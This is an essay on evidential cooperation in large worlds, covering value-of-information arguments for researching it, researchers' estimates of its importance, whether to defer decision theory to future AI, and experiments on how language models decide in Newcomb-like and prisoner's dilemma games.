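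Finnveden considers a similar possibility. An evidentialist who thinks many AI systems follow EDT, but that almost nobody did before advanced AI arrived, might conclude she has more influence on the average AI system than on the average agent in her own position. This would not necessarily make a deal easy, because the AI systems would doubt that they could influence people who don't follow EDT.

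Suppose her influence is 0.04 on each AI system and 0.02 on each agent of her own type, while an AI system's influence is 0.01 on each agent of her type and 0.1 on each other AI system. Her ratio is 2 and the AI system's is 0.1, which multiply to 0.2, so the leverages must multiply to more than 5. Finnveden is fairly convinced that the product of the ratios should be below 1 in all reasonable situations, though he hasn't worked out exactly what the agents must believe to guarantee this.

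Some people who take ECL seriously still expect it to matter a great deal. Nguyen and Aldred report that Oesterheld estimates acting on ECL is as valuable to him as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 both his own resources and those of the agents who share his values and whom he strongly influences. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told them that learning all the answers about ECL might be worth 5 to 10 per cent as much as learning how to align AI systems with human intentions. He called some of the numbers behind this estimate wild guesses, and later said that two of them were too low. Someone who accepts EDT but agrees with DiGiovanni about whom agents correlate with would probably think both estimates too high.

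## What research is worth while the theory is unsettled

Acting on ECL and studying it are separate decisions. Nguyen and Aldred, in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, think the key way to act on it is to try hard to get powerful AI systems to practise it. They say this might compete with making those systems safe. Studying ECL takes a few researchers' time. Someone could think it is not worth acting on ECL at her present credences and still want to learn more before giving up on it.

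What a researcher should study depends on what she wants to learn. Research on decision theory, such as work on blackmailers and bets about the past, might show whether a noncausal theory is right. In research on ECL itself, she would assume a noncausal theory and work out which agents one influences, what they want and which compromise to aim for.

### The price of an answer

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), explain how to calculate what an answer is worth. They start with Jonny, who sells ice cream and can reserve a stall by the beach for $10. He will make $50 there if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks each is equally likely. His expected profit from reserving is 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15, so he reserves. If he could learn the weather in advance, he would reserve only if it was going to be sunny, and his expected profit would be 0.5 × $40 = $20.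 A perfect forecast is therefore worth $5 to him, because there is a 50% chance that it would save him the $10 fee.

They propose the same method for moral questions. It also works for decision theory if we can compare gains under different theories on a common scale, as in the evidentialist's wager.

Suppose an altruist is considering a project that ECL recommends. The figures here are invented. If a noncausal theory that supports ECL is right, the project gains 90 units of value. If CDT is right, it loses 10. Her credence in the noncausal theory is 5 per cent, so acting is worth:

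0.05 × 90 − 0.95 × 10 = −5

She does better by doing nothing, which is worth 0. But suppose she could first find out which theory is right. She would have a 5 per cent chance of learning that the noncausal theory is right, in which case she would act on it and gain 90. Otherwise she would do nothing and get 0. Finding out is therefore worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, even though acting now has a negative expected value.

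| Credence in the noncausal theory | Value of acting now | Value of knowing which theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.9 | 0.09 |
| 5% | −5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 40 | 5 |
| 99% | 89 | 0.1 |

The answer is worth most at 10 per cent, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. It is worth very little to someone who is almost certain of either theory, because it would probably only confirm that she was already making the right choice.

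The value also grows with the stakes. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would use it to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. A campaign to free hens from cages would do as much good as 3.8 million such years if hens matter as much as one moral view implies, but she has only 1 per cent credence in that view and thinks the campaign does no good if it is false. The campaign is worth 38,000 years in expectation, so she chooses the malaria charity. If she could learn whether the view is true, she would have a 1 per cent chance of switching to the campaign and gaining 3.7 million more years, which is worth 37,000 years in expectation. The malaria charity provides a year for $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer.

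So a credence of 1 per cent can justify a large research budget. But the calculation assumes that the research will produce a conclusive answer, which nobody can guarantee in ethics or decision theory.

### When an answer is worth nothing

Jonny's forecast would be worthless if he were going to reserve the stall whatever the weather, or if he were too lazy to reserve it at all. A proof that CDT is false would likewise be worthless to the altruist if she wasn't going to act on ECL either way. She might have a good reason not to, since EDT also recommends refusing if her choices correlate mainly with those of agents who share her values. The proof also wouldn't change what she does if ECL only recommends promoting moral reflection and she already does that for ordinary reasons.

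Research may also fail to answer the question. If it has a one-in-ten chance of identifying the right theory and otherwise teaches her nothing, its value falls from 4.5 to 0.45. If the question is unanswerable, the value is zero. The history of the subject gives some reason for pessimism. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* cites a 1981 paper by David Lewis as the standard reference for the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer, and specialists still disagree about the complaint.

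Most research provides evidence, not proof, and evidence is useful only if it is strong enough to change a decision. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of favouring the noncausal theory if that theory is right, and a 20 per cent chance of favouring it if CDT is right. A favourable result would raise the altruist's credence from 5 to about 17 per cent, and she would act. The study is worth:

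0.05 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.7

If the two chances are 60 and 40 per cent instead, a favourable result raises her credence to only about 7 per cent. She still does nothing, so the study is worth nothing to her. However, two independent studies of this sort would raise her credence to 10.6 per cent if both were favourable, which is just enough for her to act, so together they are worth about 0.1. This matters in philosophy, where a single argument rarely changes anyone's credence much.

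### A book from the year 10,000

MacAskill and colleagues extend Moral Newcomb, the problem about doses of a cure. Before you choose between the boxes, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000. According to its blurb, our descendants have discovered the correct decision theory, with arguments so clear that they will convince everyone. The book also applies the theory to your problem. It costs $5, and you will forget what you read as soon as you have chosen, so you can't use it for anything else.

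EDT and CDT both recommend against buying the book. Under EDT, paying $5 and then taking one box is worse than just taking one box, and under CDT the same is true of taking both boxes. So if you ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends, you ought to choose without reading the book, whichever theory is correct.

MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to pay $5 for the book, and someone who hedges would agree. Suppose she has 5 per cent credence in EDT and ignores correlated agents. Without the book, she takes both boxes. The book has a 5 per cent chance of persuading her to take one box, which is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT, so reading it is worth 0.44 lives in expectation, which easily justifies the price.

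The figure of 4.5 in the altruist's case depends on the same assumption. To get that figure, she weights what she would gain under each theory by her credence in the theory, which neither EDT nor CDT tells her to do. Anyone who defends research on decision theory by the value of its answers therefore assumes that people should respond to uncertainty between theories. Someone who rejects this assumption and accepts CDT can consistently refuse to spend anything on finding out whether CDT is true.

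The book doesn't prove the assumption, and it certainly doesn't show that one ought to hedge.

But many critics of ECL research need the assumption too. Someone who calls the research premature because decision theory is unsettled is treating uncertainty between theories as a reason to act one way rather than another. Only a critic who relies on CDT being true can avoid the assumption, and that critic would have to give the same advice about the book.

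Research on decision theory might also persuade other people, which is a reason to fund it that doesn't depend on the assumption. A convinced evidentialist gains nothing from reading the book herself, but she expects it to support her side, so she could give it to someone who is about to take both boxes. A convinced causalist also expects the book to support her side, and could give it to someone who is about to leave a dose behind.

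### Evidence that an evidentialist would pay for

A convinced evidentialist can value research on ECL the way Jonny values a forecast, because she is unsure only about facts. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that EDT agents will seek evidence about their influence if getting it takes few enough resources and it could change their minds about a deal. But it isn't obvious which evidence they should want.

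His example uses a ring like the one Nguyen and Aldred describe, in which Alice may influence Bob, Bob may influence Carol, and Carol may influence Alice. Each agent can pay $1 to give $3 to the agent who may influence them. In his version, each influence is either total or absent, with equal probability. If Alice pays without learning more, her expected gain is still $0.50.

An agent can pay $0.10 to find out whether one of the influences exists. Alice might naturally check whether she influences Bob and pay Carol only if she does. If she does influence him, he will follow the same policy and pay her only if he influences Carol, so her expected payment from him falls from $1.50 to $0.75. As she now pays Carol only half the time, her expected gain is $0.75 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.15.

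Alice should instead check whether Carol influences her, and pay Carol only if so. Under the same policy, Bob pays Alice exactly when she influences him, so she still expects $1.50 from him. Her expected gain is $1.50 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

So it can be more useful for an evidentialist to study who influences her than whom she influences. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the agents commit to a policy before they learn anything and that none of them can observe or predict what the others choose. Finnveden also warns that some kinds of evidence would predictably make agents conclude that they have very little influence, as the postal worker's prediction does in Oesterheld's story. An evidentialist therefore can't assume that all research on ECL would be good for her.

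### How doubt discounts research on ECL

Research on ECL is worth less to someone who doubts EDT, but it can still be worth doing. Suppose it would find a better version of the altruist's project, which gains 290 units instead of 90 if the noncausal theory is right and still loses 10 if CDT is right. If she was going to act anyway, the discovery is worth 200 units multiplied by her credence in the noncausal theory. That is 100 units at 50 per cent credence and 20 at 10 per cent, which is still more than the value of a discovery certain to gain her 15.

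At a credence of 5 per cent, she would not have acted on the original project. The better version is worth 0.05 × 290 − 0.95 × 10 = 5, so she would now act, although she has learned nothing new about decision theory. The research is worth 5 to her rather than 10, because half of the improvement offsets the original project's expected loss. Below about 3.3 per cent, even the better version isn't worth attempting, and the research is worth nothing unless it leads to something better still.

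Research could also help by reducing the project's loss under CDT. If the loss fell from 10 to 2, the original project would be worth 0.05 × 90 − 0.95 × 2 = 2.6, and again she would act. Looking for cooperative acts with a small loss under CDT is therefore a sensible aim for researchers who can't resolve the dispute between the theories.

### Three personal guesses

Nobody has measured how much is at stake in real life. Nguyen and Aldred think the question deserves a detailed report, but they offer only a few people's personal guesses, which are estimates of different things.

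Christiano estimates that the answers about ECL are worth 5 to 10 per cent as much as those about alignment, but he assumes that an angel tells us everything we would want to know. For ECL, that includes how seriously to take its recommendations and whether we could put them into practice.

He based this on two other guesses. Working out what ECL recommends and building an appropriate AI system might be 20 per cent as good as building an aligned one, though he thought the true figure had a reasonable chance of being close to 0 or 100 per cent. Putting this into practice might also be 20 per cent as tractable as alignment. Multiplying the two gives 4 per cent, and he thought ECL could add value in other ways. He later said that both 20 per cent guesses were too low. If both were 40 per cent, the product would be 16 per cent.

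His comparison concerns perfect information, so a year of actual research on ECL would be worth much less than the angel's visit. But we shouldn't simply multiply his estimate by our credence in EDT, because he already allows for the possibility that the answers would give us little reason to act on ECL.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more one should care about helping a random distant civilisation, relative to promoting one's own values, if one accepts ECL. One way to help might be to make sure that even a misaligned AI treats other civilisations well. He guesses that ECL makes such work 1.5 to 10 times as important.

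In his model, f is how much one values a benefit to a random civilisation before considering ECL, as a fraction of how much one values the same benefit to one's own values. The ratio k is one's average influence on civilisations that don't share one's values, divided by one's average influence on those that do. ECL then multiplies the importance of helping a random civilisation by:

1 + k × (1 − f) / f

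Finnveden sets f at about 18 per cent. He thinks there is one chance in three that he will end up with simple values that a third of evolved civilisations share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values and to care about benefits to other civilisations a tenth as much as about benefits to his own. He says he feels "pretty clueless" about k and sets it at 1/3. The formula then gives a factor of about 2.5. He calls these numbers terrible, and the range of 1.5 to 10 is where he suspects he would end up if he thought about them a lot more. Other inputs give very different factors:

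| | k = 1/20 | k = 1/3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 5% | 1.95 | 7.33 | 20 |
| f = 18% | 1.23 | 2.52 | 5.56 |
| f = 50% | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2 |

If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, then k is small, and ECL changes little unless f is also small. It also changes little for someone who already cares a lot about what other civilisations want.

Finnveden deliberately leaves out how important such work was to begin with, so a tenfold increase in its importance may still leave it unimportant. He also leaves out civilisations controlled by misaligned AI systems. He expects that including them would at most double the value of this kind of work, which makes them a less promising research topic than they might seem.

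The factor of 2.5 assumes that one accepts ECL, but on the wager's common scale it can be almost as large for someone with only 5 per cent credence in a noncausal theory. Suppose correlated agents make promoting her own values 1,000 times as valuable on EDT as on CDT, and helping a random civilisation 2,500 times as valuable. Weighted by her credences, promoting her own values is then 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 = 50.95 times as valuable as on CDT alone, and helping a random civilisation is 125.95 times as valuable. The ratio between them is 2.47. Her doubt reduces the acausal value of both kinds of work by the same proportion, so it barely changes the ratio. She might instead average the factor of 2.5 with CDT's factor of 1, but that would give only 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.075.

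Oesterheld estimates that the total gain from acting on ECL is about as good as giving him and similar agents who share his values 1.5 to 5 times the resources.

Treutlein's example of two equally common types gives a rough check on this figure. With square-root returns, an agent gains as much from an even split as it would from acting alone with twice the resources, which is within Oesterheld's range. But if each type thinks only a quarter of the others have the opposite values, the gain is equivalent to having only about 1.11 times the resources. So his estimate is plausible if other values are common among correlated agents, but looks too high if they are rare.

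Averaging the three guesses or multiplying them together makes no sense. Someone could accept Oesterheld's figure and still think ECL research isn't worth doing, for example because they expect it to make no progress.

### The case for other work

Christiano's own estimate gives a reason to work on alignment instead. If the answers about ECL are worth 5 to 10 per cent as much as the answers about alignment, a researcher who could work on either should choose ECL only if a year of work on it would get her more than 10 to 20 times as far towards the answers as a year on alignment would. This might be true for some people, since few have studied ECL and Christiano thinks some obvious approaches might work. It's less likely for someone with a talent for alignment research.

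Nguyen and Aldred recommend leaving many details of ECL for later, such as exactly which agents one can cooperate with. For now, they suggest acts that benefit many values while sacrificing little of one's own. If they are right, much of the possible research wouldn't change what anyone does today, and its value depends on whether doing it early is better than doing it later.

Other research might achieve some of the same benefits without a noncausal decision theory. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Each therefore gets 1 unit of value if everyone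 chooses simulations, and 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 units if everyone chooses the shared good. But each would rather fill their own galaxy with simulations while the others choose the shared good.

ECL could solve this problem, because someone who contributes to the shared good gets evidence that correlated agents everywhere do the same. Forethought thinks each dollar could be matched more than 10^30 times over, which would make ECL far more important than the three guesses suggest. The multiplier depends on how many correlated agents share one's broader goals, compared with how many share one's personal ones. Forethought is divided on how large the multiplier is, because it is divided on how closely ways of making decisions are tied to values.

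A government could tax the million people to fund the shared good, whatever decision theory they accept. Forethought currently considers this the best causal approach, provided that many people share power. It is less optimistic about voluntary contracts, because people would still be tempted to let others pay, but would like to see more research on them. Such research would be useful even if CDT is true. Taxes can't bring about cooperation with civilisations beyond our reach, though. A dictator who controlled all the galaxies would have nobody on Earth to trade with, but under ECL could still have a reason to pay for the shared good.

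## Whether to study the question now or leave it for later

Someone can think ECL deserves research and still want to leave the work to people or AI systems that will be better at it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, comes close to this view. In a February 2024 comment, he recommended making AI philosophically competent and letting it solve decision theory before it decides whether to practise ECL.

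### Leaving decision theory to a more competent AI

Dai was responding to the suggestion that people should try to make future AI systems more likely to practise ECL. An obvious way to do this is to give an AI a decision theory that recommends ECL. Dai would not be comfortable with an AI that relied on a human-specified theory for such a choice.

Dai's doubt that people will solve decision theory in time comes partly from experience. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he recalls taking up decision theory partly because AI might need the right one. He and others made some progress, but a full solution proved very hard. He then turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy, partly because AI systems might need to be good at it.

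In her largely sympathetic reply, Nguyen attributed her lack of exciting ideas for influencing AI systems partly to her lack of technical expertise. She warned readers not to conclude too much from it, since nobody had great ideas for aligning AI when that field began either.

The two positions are partly compatible. Dai wants to delay choosing a decision theory for AI, and researchers can study how AI systems reason about such problems without choosing one for them. His plan requires some of this research, since someone has to find out whether an AI is philosophically competent before trusting its answer.

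That may be difficult. Forethought interviewed Dai about whether the philosophical and strategic competence of AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives some reasons for optimism. Philosophy doesn't require experiments, so AI systems could make progress quickly. Superintelligent systems could devise clever ways to produce philosophically competent AI. And an AI can plausibly imitate whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy.

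Faster research is of limited use if nobody can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but there is no similar test for a theory of rational choice. An AI might defend a theory more persuasively than any human and still be wrong. An AI that imitated human philosophers might not settle the matter either, because the specialists disagree.

Dai's plan also takes time. Dai has discussed a pause in AI development that would end only once people can build AI systems that are aligned and philosophically and strategically competent. Another forum user thought a later pause might do ten times as much good, because AI could then help with the work. Dai replied that there can be more than one pause, and that an early one could make later ones more likely and more useful. Without a pause, developers might make important choices about AI before a competent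 AI exists to advise them.

### Why later could be too late

In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred describe several ways humanity could lose the chance to practise ECL. People might build a misaligned AI that takes control and has no interest in ECL. The people in charge of an obedient AI might not want it to consider ECL. Or an AI might share human values but make serious mistakes about ECL because its training didn't prepare it for the subject. Work done now might help in some of these cases, while later work would be too late to help.

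They think the argument is most plausible if views on decision theory don't converge. If all capable reasoners end up with the same view wherever they start, trying to influence that view early achieves little. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in convergence should therefore expect most such efforts not to change what an AI eventually believes.

But a lack of convergence also makes it riskier to act on today's views. If equally capable reasoners can end up with different theories, people today have less reason to trust the one they favour, and building it into an AI could make a mistake permanent. This is a reason to avoid fixing an AI on either CDT or EDT before anyone has examined the alternatives properly. Dai could support research with that aim.

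Keeping the question open may take deliberate effort, because ordinary training could push an AI towards one theory without anyone intending it. Suppose a company has ten copies of a model play Ada's game. It scores each copy by its average payoff against the other nine, and reinforces the behaviour of copies that score above the group's average. If six copies give and four keep, the scores are:

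Giving: 3 × 5/9 = 1.67

Keeping: 4 × 6/9 + 1 × 3/9 = 3

The group's average is 2.2, so the training discourages giving. The same happens with any other mix of giving and keeping. Eventually every copy keeps and gets 1, although each would get 3 if they all gave. The model might just learn to keep in games like this one, or it might start to reason like a causalist elsewhere too. Researchers can test this on today's models, and the results would be most useful before developers train the systems that Dai hopes to consult.

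Nguyen and Aldred concede a conflict with alignment, but it arises mainly from attempts to change what AI systems do. Studying how existing models reason doesn't make any system harder to align.

### What language models already favour

Today's language models offer some evidence about whether AI systems will converge. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a test from a team at Redwood Research with 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Objectively correct answers exist for 407 of them, and the other 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. The test can therefore show that a model understands decision theory, but not that it has chosen the right theory, which is the judgement Dai wants to leave to AI.

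More capable models seem to lean further towards EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found this trend when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.7, and credits Oesterheld and others with establishing it in 2025. The trend is some evidence that capable AI systems will agree with one another, but weaker evidence that EDT is correct, because the models learn from overlapping text and may have absorbed the same opinions from the same authors.

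There are 17 questions on which even Opus 4.7 doesn't fully agree with EDT, not counting some that Emery Cooper, who made the Manifund appeal with Nguyen and Oesterheld, considers confounded. Cooper thinks EDT, updateless EDT and functional decision theory all give the same answer on 13 of the 17. In one of those 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. Functional decision theory rejects that choice, as does EDT if the tickle defence works. So an answer that departs from EDT may be a mistake rather than a sign of a settled preference for CDT.

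Some of the confounded questions are about whether an argument for a theory is good. A model can reject a bad argument for EDT without rejecting EDT, so counting these questions makes it look less evidentialist than it is.

Models' choices may also differ from what they say about decision theory. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten answers for each setting. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time when similarity was 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o, an older model, mixed cooperation and defection at every level.

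The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them were thinking like evidentialists. They mostly tried to get the best result for themselves, and as the score rose they appealed more often to the idea that similar players would choose alike. However, Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities, and that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Cooperation became very hard to achieve with more than two players, which is a bad sign for ECL because it involves countless players.

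The samples are small, the games are simple, and several of the models are their developers' cheaper versions. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume that AIs from different developers will approach such problems in the same way.

### When learning removes the reason to cooperate

Under EDT, waiting may have another drawback, because an agent can lose acausal influence by learning things. Ada's influence on Bea was 0.8. Suppose Ada studies how Bea reasons, and expects her influence to become either 1 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average, her influence stays at 0.8. But if she watches a recording of Bea's choice, her influence on it will be zero whatever the recording shows.

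Finnveden works out which evidence is safe in this respect. Let e stand for what Ada might learn. Her expected influence after learning it is:

Σ P(e) × [P(Bea gives | Ada gives, e) − P(Bea gives | Ada keeps, e)]

This equals Ada's original influence if e is equally likely whether she gives or keeps, so that her choice is no evidence about e. The recording doesn't meet this condition, because the chance that it shows Bea giving is 0.9 if Ada gives and 0.1 if Ada keeps.

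An evidentialist can therefore study physics or the mathematics of bargaining without expecting to lose influence. Observing what other agents choose is riskier, and can reduce her influence even on agents she hasn't observed. As an illustration, suppose she starts with no idea how many similar agents cooperate, so that every proportion from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely to her, and she treats her own choice as one more sample. Once she has seen n agents choose, her influence on each of the others is:

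1 / (n + 3)

Her influence on each remaining agent is 1/3 at first, 1/10 after she has seen seven agents and 1/100 after 97. Even 1/100 adds up to a lot over a billion remaining agents, so her total influence can still be large. But a superintelligence that had simulated a vast number of civilisations could have very little influence left on any of them. Nobody on Earth can observe distant civilisations yet, so this is more a reason to worry about what AI systems will learn than about research this year.

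Agents can also learn too much about their own bargaining position. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful. Suppose that only one of them will, that the powerful one can give up 10 units to bring the other 30, and that their choices are sure to match. While neither knows who will be powerful, agreeing to help is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 units to each. If Alice waits until she learns that she is the powerful one, she loses 10 units by helping and gains nothing.

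EDT can still recommend research. In another of Finnveden's examples, two agents can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and both can check how much influence they have on each other. Suppose the check is equally likely to show an influence of 0.5 or 0.1. Without it, the average influence is 0.3 and paying is worth 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10, so neither pays. If both check, and pay only when the influence is 0.5, each can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25. Both should therefore do the check if it costs each of them less than $0.25.

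An updateless agent could learn everything and keep cooperating. But an agent that follows ordinary evidential decision theory (EDT) can't count on becoming updateless later. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent that could redesign itself would not adopt the most natural version of updateless EDT.

In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program, and each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each of them can choose a program that never pays or an updateless one, and two updateless programs would almost certainly act the same way. Alice thinks Bob is 50% likely to deploy the updateless program, and that her own choice is no evidence about his or about what his program will do. Her updateless program would pay, since by its calculation paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice expects the same amount from Bob's side whichever program she deploys, so she saves $1 by deploying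 the one that never pays.

Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help the agents with whom the original agent was correlated, and doesn't want it to cooperate based on the successor's own new correlations. Someone who accepts EDT and leaves everything to a later AI may therefore get a worse result by her own standards, because that AI could ignore the correlations she has today. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* similarly suggests that people may need to commit to ECL early, before their influence declines.

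This also affects which research an evidentialist should do now. According to Finnveden, an evidentialist has little use for evidence about who influences her today if her successor will act only on who influences the successor. She would need to bind the successor first, or look for evidence that is relevant to both of them.

### Cautious policies for the meantime

A binding commitment is risky while people are still confused about decision theory. They could reduce the risk by specifying that it lapses if the argument for ECL turns out to be wrong. But it must not lapse merely because they learn that distant agents refused to cooperate, or they would lose the benefit of committing before they knew. The two cases may be hard to separate, since learning that most superintelligences reject ECL would also be evidence that the argument is wrong.

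For the present, Nguyen and Aldred give the less drastic advice to take a more pluralistic view of morality and try to make any very capable AI cooperative, whether or not it is aligned. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which calls itself highly speculative, suggests a similar rule that people should help other value systems considerably when they can do so at little sacrifice, and avoid harming them for small gains. This rule is sensible even for someone who rejects ECL and has only the ordinary reasons for getting along with others. But it is vague and would capture only a small part of the possible gains from trade.

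People can go further by working on goals that several value systems share, such as reducing existential risk. Someone who does this might give up a project slightly better by her own values, but if CDT is true, she has still done something she considers good. The post contrasts this with using special skills to serve a value system that others find hard to help. That could produce larger gains, but the work might be worthless or harmful by her own values, so she would need to be more confident in ECL before trying it.

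Even a popular goal can be a poor choice. Suppose three value systems are equally common. One project brings 3 units each to the first two and takes 1 unit from the third, for a total of 5. A less obvious project brings 2 units to each of the three, for a total of 6. Both do good overall, but if everyone settles for the first, people with the third set of values always lose and have no reason to take part. The post therefore warns against calling a project good for ECL without asking how people came to choose it.

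It also warns against what it calls "superrationalizing", where the rule someone thinks she follows differs from the one that guides her. A person with popular values might think only roughly about what others want, because rough thinking leads to projects she likes anyway. She might assume that everyone else will follow the same simple rule. But people with neglected values don't share her motive for thinking roughly, so her choice is poor evidence about theirs. Guarding against this mistake takes some research, even for people who plan to leave the details for later.

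### Who is working on it

The field is small, and interest in it has varied. CLR lists work from 2017 and 2018, nothing from the next four years, nine pieces from 2023, and more from 2024 and 2025. ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities. CLR doesn't say why, so attributing this to doubts about decision theory would be a guess. Its website also includes the abstract of DiGiovanni's sceptical post, but his doubts don't depend on CDT.

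The Manifund appeal by Oesterheld, Nguyen and Cooper is largely about how AI systems reason, which researchers can observe directly, unlike the values of distant civilisations. Causalists also have reasons to want this work done. Companies increasingly deploy agents built on the same few models, and whether two copies will cooperate matters to the people around them whichever decision theory is correct.
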